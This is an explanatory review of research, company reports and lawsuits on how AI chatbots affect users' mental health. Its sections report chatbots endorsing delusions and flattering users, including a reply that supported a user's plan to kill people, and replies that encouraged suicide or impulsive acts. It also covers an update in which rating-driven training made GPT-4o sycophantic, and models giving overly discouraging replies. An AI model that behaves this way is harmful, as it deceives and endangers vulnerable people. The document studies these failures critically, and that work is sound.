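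Maples and colleagues recruited participants in a way that favoured people who liked the app. They emailed users from a list and offered a $20 gift card for a survey that took 40 to 60 minutes. They accepted only students who had used Replika for more than a month, so a student who felt worse after three conversations and deleted the app couldn't take part. Maples and colleagues acknowledge the selection bias and call for more research before drawing conclusions about whether such apps work.

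Replika has also changed since then. In 2021 it combined an early language model with scripts by clinical psychologists, and it immediately referred users who mentioned suicide to a crisis line. Those safeguards may have produced some of the benefit that students credited to Replika, so the students' reports are a poorer guide to the current app than the 2026 tests by Juneja and Lomidze.

Surveys of people who lose a chatbot have similar problems. After the therapy chatbot Ash left the UK market, *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* found that 41.9% of 363 former users had felt worse than usual over the past month. Among the 88 who had sought no other support since losing it, 56.8% had felt worse, compared with about 37% of the rest. Losing Ash may have hurt people who had no other support, but feeling worse can also make it harder to look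 for help. People who missed Ash also had more reason to answer the survey, and 89.3% of those asked said they would probably use it again.

All of these surveys also leave out people who died. Suppose a chatbot kept 30 of its users from attempting suicide and contributed to the deaths of 10 others. A survey of users a year later could count the 30 but none of the 10, no matter how many people researchers contacted or how honestly they answered. Some people who survived an attempt could describe what a chatbot had said to them beforehand, but for those who died, researchers would need saved conversations or accounts from people who knew them.

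## Conversation records, case reports and court cases

Saved conversations don't depend on anyone's memory, and they can cover people who have died. But researchers can usually study only the ones that users or their families choose to share.

### Nineteen people who said a chatbot had harmed them

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people. The team, based mainly at Stanford University, advertised for volunteers between September 2025 and January 2026 and found other participants through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. Some participants had already spoken to journalists, whose reporting confirmed events described in the conversations.

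The researchers left out records that weren't in English, were hard to process or showed no sign of delusions (beliefs that don't change when evidence contradicts them). All 19 records therefore contain delusional thinking. They can show how chatbots behave in these conversations but not how common such conversations are.

The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the records and defined 28 types of message, such as a chatbot claiming to be conscious or a user describing loneliness. Google's Gemini 3 Flash model then scored how well each message fitted each type, using the three messages before it as context. The researchers labelled 560 messages themselves to check the model, and it matched their majority view on 78%.

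In the average participant's record, the chatbot endorsed a delusional belief in 29.4% of its messages, and the user expressed one in 15.5% of theirs. The gap doesn't show that the beliefs started with the chatbots, which tend to write longer messages and so have more room to endorse something. In a check of Gemini's labels, the researchers agreed that 9 of the 12 messages it had flagged did endorse a delusion, so the 29.4% figure is probably roughly right.

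A much less reliable figure is that chatbots gave the user or their ideas grand importance in 37.5% of messages. Gemini flagged these messages, but the researchers agreed with only 4 of 13 such flags. The chatbots also affirmed users in 65% of messages, where affirming includes comfort and reassurance as well as praise for ideas. Like the "supportive or mirroring" label in the Replika test, this definition mixes soothing with endorsement.

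Conversations with messages expressing romantic interest went on for more than twice as long. Moore and colleagues point out that such messages could keep people talking or result from long conversations.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) examined how each side's messages influenced what came next in records from 19 participants. Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, while its influence on them lasted longer. The strongest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, so a user might introduce a false belief that the chatbot then keeps bringing back. This is a statistical pattern, but it fits the experiment in which Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced one concerning reply and made the next five somewhat safer.

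Where the model was known, 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew one version of that model because it flattered users too much. *DelusionEval* (2026) gave current models conversation histories from 18 people who had been through such episodes, and the models still showed behaviour linked to delusions.

Psychiatrists have also described individual patients. Moore and colleagues cite one detailed case report and a search of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients whom chatbot use may have harmed. Case notes can record a diagnosis and what happened later, information the Stanford team mostly lacked. But a patient's account of a chatbot conversation is less reliable than a transcript.

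### Replies to talk of suicide and violence

Two of the Stanford researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 suicidal messages and 82 violent ones, then examined how the chatbots responded. A response could fall into more than one row.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal messages | After violent messages |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
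| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or helped with the act | 9.9% | 33.3% |

One sentence in the paper gives 17% for encouraging or helping with violence. The chart and the researchers' summary both give 33.3%, so the 17% may be a mistake.

In one conversation, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first and then, if he still wanted to, take revenge with her beside him. The reply appeared to delay the plan but endorsed it.

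The percentages are less certain than the example because Gemini labelled the responses, although the researchers checked the users' messages by hand. In the accuracy check, people agreed with only 3 of 10 flags for helping with violence, and 3 of 10 for self-harm. If the same error rate applied here, the 33.3% would fall to about 10%. The true figure is probably higher, because a flag is more likely to be right when the user has just threatened someone.

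These figures also come from very few people. Only three participants wrote five or more of the suicidal messages, and only two wrote five or more of the violent ones. A single long conversation could therefore change the percentages considerably.

The chatbots in these records acknowledged violent feelings far more often than they discouraged violence. Purely soothing replies would produce the same pattern, but the records can't show whether the replies calmed anyone. One participant, who believed that AI was conscious and that OpenAI was committing genocide, died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. The conversation shows what the chatbot wrote up to that point, but not whether different replies would have changed the outcome.

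### Character.AI users who shared their chats

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, without selecting them for having been harmed. 237 of them also donated conversations, totalling 464,687 messages.

Only 11.8% of survey participants named companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51.0% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". Among those who donated conversations, 92.9% had at least one that the researchers' software classed as companionship. People who open an app for entertainment may not think they are seeking emotional support, so survey questions about their main purpose can undercount it.

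Participants who named companionship as their main purpose had lower well-being than other participants (β = −0.48, plausible range −0.70 to −0.25). The link was stronger among those who used the app intensively or told it more about themselves. Across all participants, however, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being. Time spent with a chatbot is therefore a poor measure of risk unless researchers also know what people use it for.

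People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from the app, so loneliness could explain part of the link. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed Character.AI users twice, reports that sustained companionship with chatbots predicts less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. Something else, such as a break-up, could lead to both the companionship and the lower well-being.

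The well-being score covered life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging, but not behaviour. In 30.7% of the donated sessions, users acted out dark or taboo scenarios with a chatbot, but role-play isn't evidence that someone intends to do the same thing in real life.

### OpenAI's count of suicidal conversations

Companies can count conversations on a scale that no outside researcher can match. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gave the number of weekly users at the time as more than 800 million:

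> 800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

The weekly figure of 1.2 million counts people who expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, whether the chatbot helped them, made them worse or didn't affect them. Most would presumably have had these thoughts without ChatGPT. Multiplying the figure by 52 wouldn't give a yearly total, since the same person may appear in many weeks.

Some of the 1.2 million may also be errors. OpenAI explains that its software has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and that this matters most when the thing it is looking for is rare. Suppose that 1,000 in every million users really have such a conversation. Software that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags just 0.1% of everyone else would produce:

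1. 900 correct flags, from the 1,000 real cases.
2. 999 false alarms, from the other 999,000 users.
3. A reported rate of 1,899 per million, or about 0.19%, nearly double the true rate of 0.1%.

These error rates are invented, and real software could instead miss more cases than it wrongly adds. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change substantially as its methods improved, so a later rise or fall wouldn't necessarily mean that users had changed.

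OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 led to 65% fewer replies that broke its own guidelines on suicide and self-harm. It didn't give the rate before the update, so the number of such replies that remained is unknown. In difficult test conversations, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. They agreed on 71% to 77% of ratings across the mental health topics they reviewed. These figures all describe the chatbot's replies, and OpenAI published nothing comparable about what the 1.2 million people did next.

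### When a chatbot's alerts go to clinicians

*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, published October 2026) went further by contacting participants. The study recruited adults online to use Sona, a well-being chatbot, and alerted a team of clinicians whenever a participant reported any thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead on the PHQ-9 questionnaire. In the second phase, which admitted only people with at least mild symptoms, software also checked conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts.

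Clinicians tried to contact each person about 11 minutes after the alert, on average. They asked about past suicide attempts and about recent and current suicidal thoughts.

| | Phase 1 (April 2026) | Phase 2 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 624 | 650 |
| Alerts | 81 | 284 |
| People who triggered an alert | 81 | 172 |
| People whom clinicians reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |
| Follow-up assessments completed | 22 | 71 |
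| Found no risk | 15 | 30 |
| Found some risk, but no suicidal thoughts at that moment | 7 | 40 |
| Found suicidal thoughts at that moment | 0 | 1 |

Almost half of the follow-up assessments (45 of 93) found no risk, but not all of the alerts that led to them were false alarms. Because the PHQ-9 covers the previous two weeks, some people may have felt better by the time a clinician called. Others may have denied suicidal thoughts to a stranger who could send the police.

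The conversation software did better on a separate set of test conversations that clinicians had labelled. It flagged all 58 that contained active suicidal thoughts and only 2 of the 309 that contained no warning signs. But this comparison left out borderline conversations, which are the hardest to judge. Also, only 50 of the 284 alerts in the second phase came from conversations, and the rest came from the questionnaire.

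The one person who was thinking of suicide during an assessment had also triggered an alert at the start of the study, when clinicians tried and failed to reach them by phone, email and text. A month later the person triggered another alert, replied by text and described concrete plans. A clinician called the county crisis service, and police visited. The person told the police they didn't intend to die, and was not taken to hospital. The crisis service followed up.

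This case is a reason to worry about the 155 people whom clinicians never reached. About two-thirds of them (103) kept talking to Sona after the alert, so they were still willing to type to a chatbot even if they didn't answer a call. Glasner and colleagues suggest that future studies could test safety questions delivered by the chatbot itself. That might reach more people, but software would again be assessing their risk.

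Seven participants who had triggered an alert gave interviews. They generally appreciated hearing from a person, and one said it felt good to know that people were concerned. Several were surprised that anyone had called, even though the app had warned them.

After 30 days, 130 of the people who had initially reported such thoughts answered the questionnaire again, and 67 no longer reported them. The study had no comparison group, so some or all of this improvement might have happened anyway. It shows that clinicians can respond quickly to a chatbot's alerts, but not whether their calls prevented any self-harm.

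### What the lawsuits allege

Court cases can reveal private conversations that researchers would not otherwise see. But a complaint gives only the plaintiff's side, and plaintiffs choose excerpts that help their case.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco after their 16-year-old son died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT guided him towards suicide. In a court filing that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

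Both sides could be right about what ChatGPT wrote. In Transluce's simulated conversations, the same reply sometimes contained both harmful material and a message urging the user to get help. A count of referrals also can't show whether any led to help, and the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues found no detectable link between referrals and getting help.

Outside court, OpenAI has acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT can give answers that go against its safeguards, and has described work to keep those safeguards reliable in long conversations. The company then began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that follow safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

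More families have sued since. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died after conversations with ChatGPT about human flourishing. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said the conversations had led Mathias to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. If this is accurate, what may have sounded like praise contributed to the harm. Tech Justice Law (2026), which is bringing the case, accuses OpenAI of negligence.

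A San Francisco court is now handling many of the California cases together. KQED reported on 1 December 2026 that the families were still learning whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They coordinated the eight suits, which share long passages. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about a harmful product. The alleged harms include ChatGPT encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and promoting or failing to discourage suicide and violence.

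The states also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and keep talking, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The allegation treats warmth and agreement as parts of one design. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, agreement affected people's willingness to repair a quarrel and a warm style did not, so a remedy aimed at warmth might fail to address the cause.

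OpenAI has responded that it already has protections for children and wants policies that cover the whole industry. It added that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten use it for learning, information or similar purposes (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That average could still include a small number of teenagers who spend hours a day on ChatGPT, and the lawsuits are about those teenagers.

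The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties. With an earlier suit from Florida, nine state courts are set to consider similar claims and could reach different conclusions.

In another case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A judge could accept those arguments without deciding whether the conversations made the shooting more likely, so a ruling for or against OpenAI would not by itself be evidence of how chatbots affect people.

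### From cases to rates

Transcripts and court records can establish that a chatbot endorsed a dangerous plan and show, message by message, how the conversation reached that point. One authentic example refutes the claim that chatbots never do this. Developers can also use it to find where the chatbot could have replied differently.

Examples can't show how common the pattern is. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases in which long chatbot conversations had led people to outlandish beliefs. Nobody knows what share of all cases these are, or how many people had similar conversations without coming to harm.

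Conversation records, case reports and court cases also cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. More than a million people a week tell a chatbot about suicidal plans, and some of them would later attempt suicide even if the chatbot had no effect. Their families would still find the conversations, and some of the replies would look terrible.

To estimate whether chatbots raise or lower the rate of harm, researchers would need at least four counts:

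1. The people at risk who confided in a chatbot during a given period, with each person counted once.
2. Those among them who then harmed themselves or someone else.
3. The same two numbers for similar people who didn't confide in a chatbot.
4. The kinds of reply that people received, both those who went on to do harm and those who didn't.

OpenAI's estimate is a rough version of the first count, for one company and one week. The lawsuits supply a few instances of the second. An invented example shows why the third matters so much:

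| | Confided in a chatbot | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| People with suicidal thoughts | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Suicide attempts in the next month | 200 | 250 |

Suppose the two groups were alike to begin with, so that 250 of the chatbot users would have attempted suicide without it. The chatbot helped 80 of them to hold back and drove 30 other people to an attempt:

> 250 − 80 + 30 = 200

Journalists and courts could discover all 30 people the chatbot harmed, but they could not identify the 80 it helped, because those people made no attempt. Anyone judging from the known cases would conclude that the chatbot was dangerous, although attempts fell by a fifth. If the chatbot had instead harmed 80 people and helped 30, attempts would have risen to 300, but a survey of survivors could still have made it look helpful.

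A lower total wouldn't excuse the 30 attempts if a safer reply could have prevented them without losing the benefit to the other 80. So researchers need the fourth count as well as the first three.

Real groups would differ more. People who confide in a chatbot may be lonelier than those who don't, or more willing to look for help. Researchers would also have to link companies' records of conversations to hospitals' and coroners' records of attempts and deaths. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised reports of harm with independent researchers and public health authorities. These reports would include worrying conversations that ended without reported harm, which families have no reason to take to court.

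## How user ratings and satisfaction measures shape what chatbots say

The eight states suing OpenAI allege that it designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable. A chatbot can also become agreeable without anyone intending it, because companies train chatbots partly on which replies people like and often judge new versions the same way.

### From a choice between two replies to a trained chatbot

Language models first learn to predict text. Developers then train them further to give the kinds of reply people want. A common method starts with choices between two replies:

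1. The model writes two replies to the same message. For the user whose friend mocked them at a party, reply A might soothe and say "Post them", while reply B soothes and suggests another way to see the friend.
2. A person reads both and picks the better one. Raters do this for a large number of pairs.
3. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each reply a score, *r*.
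4. The chatbot writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the chatbot so that it gives high-scoring replies more often.

The reward model's scores translate into choices through this formula:

> P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If both replies have the same score, the formula gives 50%. If A scores one point higher, it gives 73%.

A chatbot trained only for a high score may learn to write odd text that the reward model scores well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty that grows as the chatbot's replies become less like those of the model they started with.

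An idealised example shows how much a mild preference among raters can change a chatbot's replies. Suppose a chatbot gives only two kinds of reply, which differ only in whether they endorse the user's plan. The chatbot initially endorses the plan 30% of the time, raters pick the endorsing reply 60% of the time, and developers set the penalty strength at 0.1.

1. The reward gap that matches the raters' choices is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.405.
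2. Once training has gone as far as the penalty allows, it has multiplied the odds of an endorsing reply by exp(0.405 ÷ 0.1), or about 57.7.
3. The odds started at 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 0.429, so they end at about 24.7.
4. Odds of 24.7 to 1 mean that the chatbot endorses about 96% of the time.

Raters rejected the endorsing reply in four out of ten choices, but the trained chatbot almost always gives it. Training favours whichever reply scores higher rather than reproducing the raters' split, and only the penalty limits this.

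| Raters who pick the endorsing reply | Endorsement after training, penalty 0.1 | Endorsement after training, penalty 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.7% | 16% |
| 45% | 5% | 22% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 55% | 76% | 39% |
| 60% | 96% | 49% |

If raters are equally likely to choose a reply that endorses the user's behaviour and one that doesn't, the reward gap is zero and the chatbot still endorses the behaviour 30% of the time. This would happen if raters didn't notice the endorsement and it didn't sway them. Collecting more of their ratings wouldn't lower that rate, however harmful the endorsement was.

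The example shows why a preference too slight to interest a survey researcher could matter to a developer. The percentages in a real product would probably be different, because real replies vary in many ways at once, reward models make mistakes, and companies combine several signals.

### Endorsement that readers miss

Chi and colleagues tested whether ordinary readers notice endorsement. They collected 2,991 Reddit posts, about half from people venting and half from people asking for advice. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answered each post three times, once without instructions, once as a close friend of the writer and once as the writer's licensed therapist.

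Two LLM judges from other companies then scored nearly 9,000 replies on nine behaviours, three each for soothing, reframing and endorsement. Each soothing behaviour appeared in 80% to 93% of replies, and each endorsing behaviour appeared in 19% to 40%.

| Change from the replies without instructions, in standard deviations | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframing | −0.08 | +0.22 |
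| Endorsement | +0.21 | −0.10 |

The friend and therapist personas both soothed more than the uninstructed model, but the friend endorsed more than that model and the therapist endorsed less. A developer can therefore make a chatbot more comforting without making it more agreeable. Chi and colleagues found the same pattern with other models and differently worded instructions.

Compared with the therapist, the friend agreed more often with the writer's explanation of events (by 13 percentage points) and with the writer's judgement of other people (by 7 points), but it was no more likely to heighten the emotion. A chatbot that calmly says "She set out to humiliate you" is giving this kind of agreement.

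Replies to people venting contained more endorsement than replies to people asking for advice, by 0.31 standard deviations. The gap between friend and therapist was also wider for venting. People who vent write differently and about different things, but the difference in endorsement remained after adjusting for topic, conflict and negative feeling. An angry user who vents may therefore get more agreement than one who asks what to do.

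To test ordinary readers, Chi and colleagues recruited 94 American adults. Each read one post and the three replies to it, without knowing that a chatbot had written the replies. They marked which behaviours each reply contained and rated how helpful and desirable it was. Two annotators from a university counselling programme had independently marked 60 of the 90 replies, and the researchers used these marks as the standard for comparison.

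| Behaviour | Ordinary readers noticed it when both annotators had marked it | Ordinary readers reported none when both annotators had found none |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsement | 60% | 86% |

The 60% comes from 18 of 30 instances, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. On these numbers, endorsement isn't clearly harder to notice than reframing. Agreement between individual readers is stronger evidence that it is harder to notice. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, readers reached 0.29 for soothing and 0.27 for reframing, but only 0.08 for endorsement.

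The two annotators also found endorsement hard to judge. They agreed well about soothing (0.80) but only moderately about endorsement (0.40), so some of the endorsement that readers missed may have been debatable. Both LLM judges came closer to the annotators' average on endorsement (0.63 and 0.65) than the ordinary readers did (0.41). A company could use an LLM judge to find endorsement that its users don't report, although the judge may have some of the same weaknesses as the model it is judging.

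Readers rated the replies about equally helpful: 2.87 out of 4 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for the model without instructions. The friend and therapist ratings differed by less than half a point, the margin within which Chi and colleagues had decided in advance to treat them as equivalent. That margin is generous. The friend may have had an advantage of up to 0.27 points, and in the worked example a slight preference changed a chatbot a great deal.

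Equal ratings also don't show that readers are indifferent to endorsement. The friend endorsed only about 0.3 standard deviations more than the therapist and also reframed less, so any preference for endorsement would have been hard to detect. Readers might also prefer a reply because of its endorsement without recognising it, and so not tick the box for "agrees with the writer's view of others".

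The readers were also judging strangers' troubles. A person who was humiliated would probably welcome the reply "She set out to humiliate you" more than a stranger would, and chatbot companies collect their ratings from the person who was humiliated.

### Which style users choose

Studies in which people discussed their own problems with a chatbot and rated it seem to have conflicting results. Cheng et al. and Ibrahim et al. found that people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, but Conlon and Schwardmann found that people liked a more sycophantic chatbot slightly less.

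| Study | What the researchers compared the agreeing chatbot with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chats about real quarrels | A disapproving chatbot | The agreeing chatbot scored 0.46 points higher for quality, on a seven-point scale |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, advice on a personal situation | A neutral and a challenging chatbot | 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeing chatbot |
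| Conlon and Schwardmann, mostly economic decisions | An ordinary chatbot that was already somewhat sycophantic | The more sycophantic chatbot scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness, on a five-point scale |

In the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, people also trusted the agreeing chatbot more and were about 13% more willing to return to it. Some described such chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest" even when the chatbots only repeated their own views. In the experiment with warm and neutral styles, warmth had no significant effect on how people rated the quality of the replies or on whether they would come back, so participants were rewarding agreement rather than friendliness.

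But each participant in the live chats talked to only one chatbot, either agreeing or disapproving, so nobody chose between the two. The difference in ratings may also partly reflect people's dislike of disapproval. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 participants each chat briefly with an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabelled and in random order, then pick the one they would most like to continue with. If people had chosen at random, about 33% would have picked the agreeing one.

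Just over half of the people chose a chatbot that agreed with them. They mostly said that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice, so people can evidently tell the difference between being understood and being well advised.

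People made this choice after only three exchanges with each chatbot, but the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that their preference would not have faded. Its participants kept finding the agreeing chatbot more helpful than the neutral one, and they felt increasingly understood by it.

Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot that already tended to agree with users with a more sycophantic version. After each chat, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it was and said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later decision, knowing that their answer might count. The more sycophantic version did slightly worse on all three measures. About 65% of people wanted the same chatbot again, and extra sycophancy lowered that share by 1.5 percentage points, a difference that could fairly easily be due to chance.

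These results are consistent if people like agreement only up to a point. They would prefer agreement to disapproval or neutrality, but more agreement than an ordinary chatbot gives would not please them more. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already be close to the level of agreement users like best.

The type of task probably matters too. A participant forecasting a company's earnings for a bonus wants the right number, and the more sycophantic chatbot gave the right answer less often. Someone describing a quarrel has no right answer to check and may mainly want to feel understood. Participants' slight dislike of extra sycophancy in economic tasks is therefore weak evidence about what the user at the party would choose.

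Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because users reward it. If this incentive were making chatbots steadily more agreeable, newer models should be more sycophantic than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this by sending 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Every model raised more points for the user's leaning than against it, but the share of supporting points had not risen since 2024. It fell by an estimated 0.24 percentage points a year, a change that chance could easily explain.

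The flat trend suggests that chatbots aren't flattering people more each year, but it doesn't show that user ratings have no influence. Chatbots that had already reached the level of flattery users like would also show no trend. The 60 messages were about economic decisions and similar topics, so the result offers little reassurance about relationship advice. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an analysis of tens of thousands of real conversations in which sycophancy was most common in relationship advice.

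People's general preferences can also differ from what they rate highly during a chat. In one survey, adults with recent mental health problems rated honesty above warmth, but a company that trains its chatbot on user ratings relies on users' immediate reactions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which user ratings probably made a chatbot more sycophantic. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Such replies are the most likely to do damage when someone is about to post a friend's private messages.

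OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's replies, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

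Extending the idealised example shows how this might happen. Suppose the main signal takes 0.5 points off an endorsing reply and users' ratings add 0.405. The endorsing reply is then 0.095 points behind, and training lowers endorsement from 30% to about 14%. If other changes then halve the weight of the main signal, it takes off only 0.25 points. The endorsing reply is now 0.155 points ahead, and endorsement rises to about 67%, although users' preferences haven't changed.

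OpenAI had several chances to notice the model's sycophancy before release. The model did well on standard behaviour tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their ratings and use with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

Some of the expert testers who talk to OpenAI's new models before release said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Several were more worried about a change in its tone and style, and nobody had told testers to look for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because users had rated it well, and has since called this the wrong decision.

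By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that the model wasn't behaving as it should. That night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

This account is better evidence of how the company made its decision than of what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that the signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings "likely" amplified the shift. It didn't publish a comparison of versions trained with and without those ratings, or any count of people who acted on the model's encouragement.

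OpenAI's post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help if people tire of flattery. But in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people were still more satisfied with the agreeing chatbot than with the neutral one after three weeks, even though its users became slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral chatbot's users. A company that measured only satisfaction with the chatbot would have judged the agreeing version a success.

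In its second post, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back a model over its behaviour even when users rated it well. It also admitted that it had not made personal advice a main focus of its safety work, because far fewer people had used ChatGPT for this a year earlier.

### What companies measure besides satisfaction

In October 2025 OpenAI added two sets of tests to its system card for GPT-5, the document that describes how the company tested the model and what it found. One set covers replies that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and the other covers mental health. A chatbot could easily do well on user satisfaction and badly on dependence, because users who depend on it will probably rate it highly.

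OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the update that accompanied these tests. More than 170 mental health experts helped the company prepare the update. OpenAI's graders found that, after the update, 97.6% of replies in the dependence tests and 92.6% in the mental health tests followed its policies. Because the graders are language models and OpenAI chose difficult conversations, these results don't show how often ChatGPT breaks those policies in ordinary use.

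OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests using conversations about self-harm or violence in which no single message reveals the danger. The model has to infer the user's intent from the whole conversation and calm the situation. OpenAI reports large gains on these tests. It also runs them with a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations. Without it, the model might cheerfully answer an innocent-sounding question from a user who mentioned a plan for self-harm or violence days earlier.

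OpenAI tests replies to under-18s separately, in six categories including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, in all six. OpenAI trains the model not to present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real relationships, and to encourage those who need support to talk to a parent, teacher, counsellor or someone else they trust.

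Anthropic also assesses what it calls user wellbeing. It has described two main areas of this work: how its Claude models handle conversations about suicide and self-harm, and how far they tell users what they want to hear. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports mental health results comparable to those of Claude Opus 5. A stable overall result can hide changes in a chatbot's behaviour, such as those Nepal and colleagues found between Opus 5.5 and its predecessor.

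Reducing sycophancy can make a chatbot too negative. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. In the worked example, if raters chose the endorsing reply only 40% of the time, training would nearly eliminate endorsement, even for users whose friends really had been cruel. Measuring both faults lets a developer see whether reducing one has increased the other.

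Newer models don't always improve on these measures. Anthropic found that some replies to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, also from June 2026. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat service. A company that builds a companion app on one of these models writes its own system prompt, so it would have to find and fix the problem itself.
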